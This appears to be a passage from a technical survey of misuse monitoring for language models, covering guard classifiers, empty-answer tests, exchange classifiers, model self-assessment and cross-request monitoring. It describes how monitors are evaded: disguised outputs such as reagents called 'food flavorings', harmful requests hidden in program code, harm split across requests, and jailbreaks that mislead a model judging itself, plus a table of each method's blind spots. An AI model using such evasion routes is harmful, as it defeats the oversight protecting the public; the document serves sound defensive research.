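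All four guards did better when the same text was in the answer position than in the prompt position. WildGuard improved most, with an average gain of 0.32 in AUROC. On the TRIDENT benchmark, its AUROC in prompt mode was only 0.51 to 0.60, close to chance. Since the words were identical, the gain must come from how the guards learned to treat each position. The cases weren't real exchanges, so the size of the effect may not carry over to live traffic. But some of the guards' advantage on finished answers probably doesn't come from the extra information in those answers.

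### Reading the answer together with its prompt

A judge can also read an answer without its prompt. Wang and colleagues, who developed ForeSight, give an external judge only the model's text and instruct it to label refusals as safe. In borderline cases, it should label the text harmful only if the reply "materially enables concrete harm". A frightening question can't bias such a judge, but the judge also can't interpret an answer such as "Yes, the second one", which might refer to a restaurant or a poison.

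Attackers can exploit systems that judge only finished answers. Anthropic describes "output obfuscation", in which the prompt tells the model to disguise its answer. In one example, the model calls chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the answer seems to be about cooking to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Other attackers used metaphors and riddles. In a second kind of attack, reconstruction, the attacker disguises the harmful request instead. They might scatter it through the functions of a large program and ask the model to extract the message and respond to it.

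Disguising a request can make the model's answers less accurate. Some of these jailbreaks reduced the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. Random guessing would average 25%. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers can find versions that preserve more of the model's ability.

Such attacks led Anthropic to replace its separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that reads both. In tests with human attackers, the change cut successful jailbreaks by more than half.

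That fits Cunningham and colleagues' published counts, which imply a 53% fall in serious vulnerabilities per attempt. But attackers found only two such vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, and there would be about a 21% chance of finding so few even if the true rate hadn't changed. The counts are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The mechanism is more convincing, because a classifier can't decode "food flavorings" without the prompt that defines it.

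Some guards give separate verdicts on the request and the response. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a guard that reads both and judges whether each is safe and whether the response is a refusal. If there is no response yet, the guard leaves out the response verdict. Separate verdicts let an operator block unsafe answers, let refusals through and keep a record of harmful requests.

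More context may help in conversations too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that receive a single message from the assistant with monitors that receive the whole transcript so far. Both kinds score one message at a time from 1 to 10. For monitors that run locally, the benchmark averages five ratings. If the software can't read a rating, the benchmark records it as 1, the safest score, so a monitor that refuses to rate a disturbing transcript will appear to have rated it harmless.

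### The test with empty answers

Another problem with giving a guard the prompt is that the guard may score the prompt instead of the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this in their study of guard calibration. They took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardTest, replaced every answer with a single space, and asked three versions of Llama Guard to classify the answer. They also tried a single space as both prompt and answer. The table shows the average probability each guard gave to "safe".

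| Guard | Blank prompt | Safe prompts | Unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 73.1% | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 62.9% | 16.4% |

An empty answer can't break a policy, so a guard that judged only the answer would give it a probability of "safe" close to 100%, whatever the prompt. Llama Guard 3 did this when the prompt was also blank. With a real prompt, its probability of "safe" fell sharply, and much further if the prompt was unsafe. The gap between safe and unsafe prompts grew from 33 percentage points in the first version of Llama Guard to about 47 in the third.

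These figures are average probabilities, so 16.4% doesn't mean that Llama Guard 3 labelled 16 of the 100 answers safe. The guards may rarely have seen empty answers in training, and the prompt may have less influence when the answer contains real text. But Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard had the same fault with real answers.

In the example with a million prompts, an operator who mistook a perfect judge of prompts for a judge of answers would stop 50 unsafe answers rather than 135. The judge would miss all 100 unsafe answers that follow harmless-looking prompts, and catching those is a main reason for judging answers.

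The fault also distorts measurements of query risk. The 1,000 harmful prompts in the example lead to 50 unsafe answers and 950 safe ones. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of the safe answers because of the prompt, it adds 95 false cases to the 50 real ones, and the measured risk nearly triples. Blocking refusals does little damage in live use, but counting them as unsafe answers in a test makes the model look much more dangerous than it is.

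### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

The model that writes the answer can also judge it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It adds one sentence of explanation.

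Each check takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the software processes only the new instruction and the assessment. According to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, a check uses about ten extra tokens and raises total computing costs by less than 2%. That increase is far smaller than the one from Anthropic's first classifiers, though the company's newer probe system also adds little. Ten tokens are too few for a full explanation, so the figure may describe conversations in which Claude finds nothing wrong.

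On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a language model following written instructions, had flagged as potentially harmful. It flagged 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with the classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose all of the classifier's flags are correct but cover only 80% of the truly harmful conversations. Self-assessment finds 78% of those, or 62% of the total. Its true recall is then between 62%, if it finds none of the conversations the classifier missed, and 82%, if it finds all of them. The lower figure is more likely if the two models tend to miss the same kinds of conversations.

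Some of the apparent false positives may be real misuse. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. Prothom Alo reports a case from August in which the system found more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related conduct linked to one customer, which Anthropic reported to the authorities. Such a discovery shows that self-assessment can catch additional misuse, but not how often its extra flags are correct.

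Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers. If the classifier would flag 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations and the 1% applies to the rest, self-assessment flags 780 of those 1,000 and 9,990 others, so only about 7% of its flags match the classifier's. The priority score therefore matters because it lets reviewers start with the most urgent cases.

Self-assessment also doesn't measure only how harmful the response is, even though it happens after the answer. It checks whether the conversation involves a harmful request and records refusals separately, so a user who asks for bomb instructions can be correctly flagged even if the model refuses. That suits a team looking for dangerous users, but a tester who counted every flag as an unsafe answer would repeat the mistake in the empty-answer test.

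The model's general knowledge may help it recognise new kinds of misuse. Prothom Alo reports that researchers removed some types of fraud and cyberattack from the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of them. Zhang and colleagues also expect assessments to improve as the models do. A more capable model may give more dangerous answers, but it also becomes better at assessing them.

Self-assessment is vulnerable to attacks on the model because the same model does the judging. If a jailbreak convinces Claude that a request is legitimate research, Claude may repeat that conclusion in its assessment. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the system may miss harmful activity, especially when users try to bypass its safeguards. Self-assessment also only flags conversations for later investigation, while separate real-time safeguards handle the blocking.

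### Harm spread over many requests

A check on a single exchange can miss a harmful project even if it covers both the prompt and the answer. An attacker can ask for one harmless-looking part at a time and combine the parts outside the conversation. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

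Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which opened to eligible customers on November 23, 2026, look for patterns across many requests. When the system detects something suspicious, it creates a report that lists the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back, because Anthropic has no access to the prompts and answers. This protects the customer's data, but it depends on the customer to investigate its own users honestly.

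### The methods side by side

The table compares these checks with the methods from earlier sections. Costs and delays are for typical uses, and a system can combine several of these approaches.

| Method | What it reads | Access needed | Cost | Delay | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | Request | Prompt text | One guard pass per prompt | Short, before the answer | Unsafe answer to a harmless-looking prompt |
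| Activation probe on the prompt | Model's activations | Hidden states | Almost none | Almost none | Jailbreak unlike the training prompts |
| Prefix Probing | Probabilities of stock openings | Token probabilities | Small if the software reuses the prompt's processing | About 0.02 to 0.25 seconds on a 70-billion-parameter model | Jailbreak that makes the model agree |
| Repeated sampling | Many answers to one prompt | Ability to query the model, and a judge | Hundreds to millions of answers | Too long for live use | Wording that nobody tested |
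| Prediction from tested prompts | New prompt, with earlier samples as training data | Sampled answers for training | High once, then low | Short | New kind of jailbreak |
| Streaming guard | Prompt and answer so far | Text as it appears, sometimes token probabilities | Repeated scoring during the answer | Little | Disguised harm, or words already shown |
| Answer-only judge | Finished answer | Answer text | One guard pass per answer | Full answer, if the operator holds it back | Code that only the prompt explains |
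| Exchange classifier | Prompt and answer together | Both texts | High alone, low behind a probe | Little if it streams, otherwise the full answer | Harm spread over separate requests |
| Self-assessment | Whole conversation | The answering model | Under 2% extra compute, as reported | None for the user, but too late to block | Attack that also misleads the model as judge |
| Monitoring across requests | Many exchanges | Stored transcripts | Storage and reviewers' time | After the event | Attack split between unconnected accounts |
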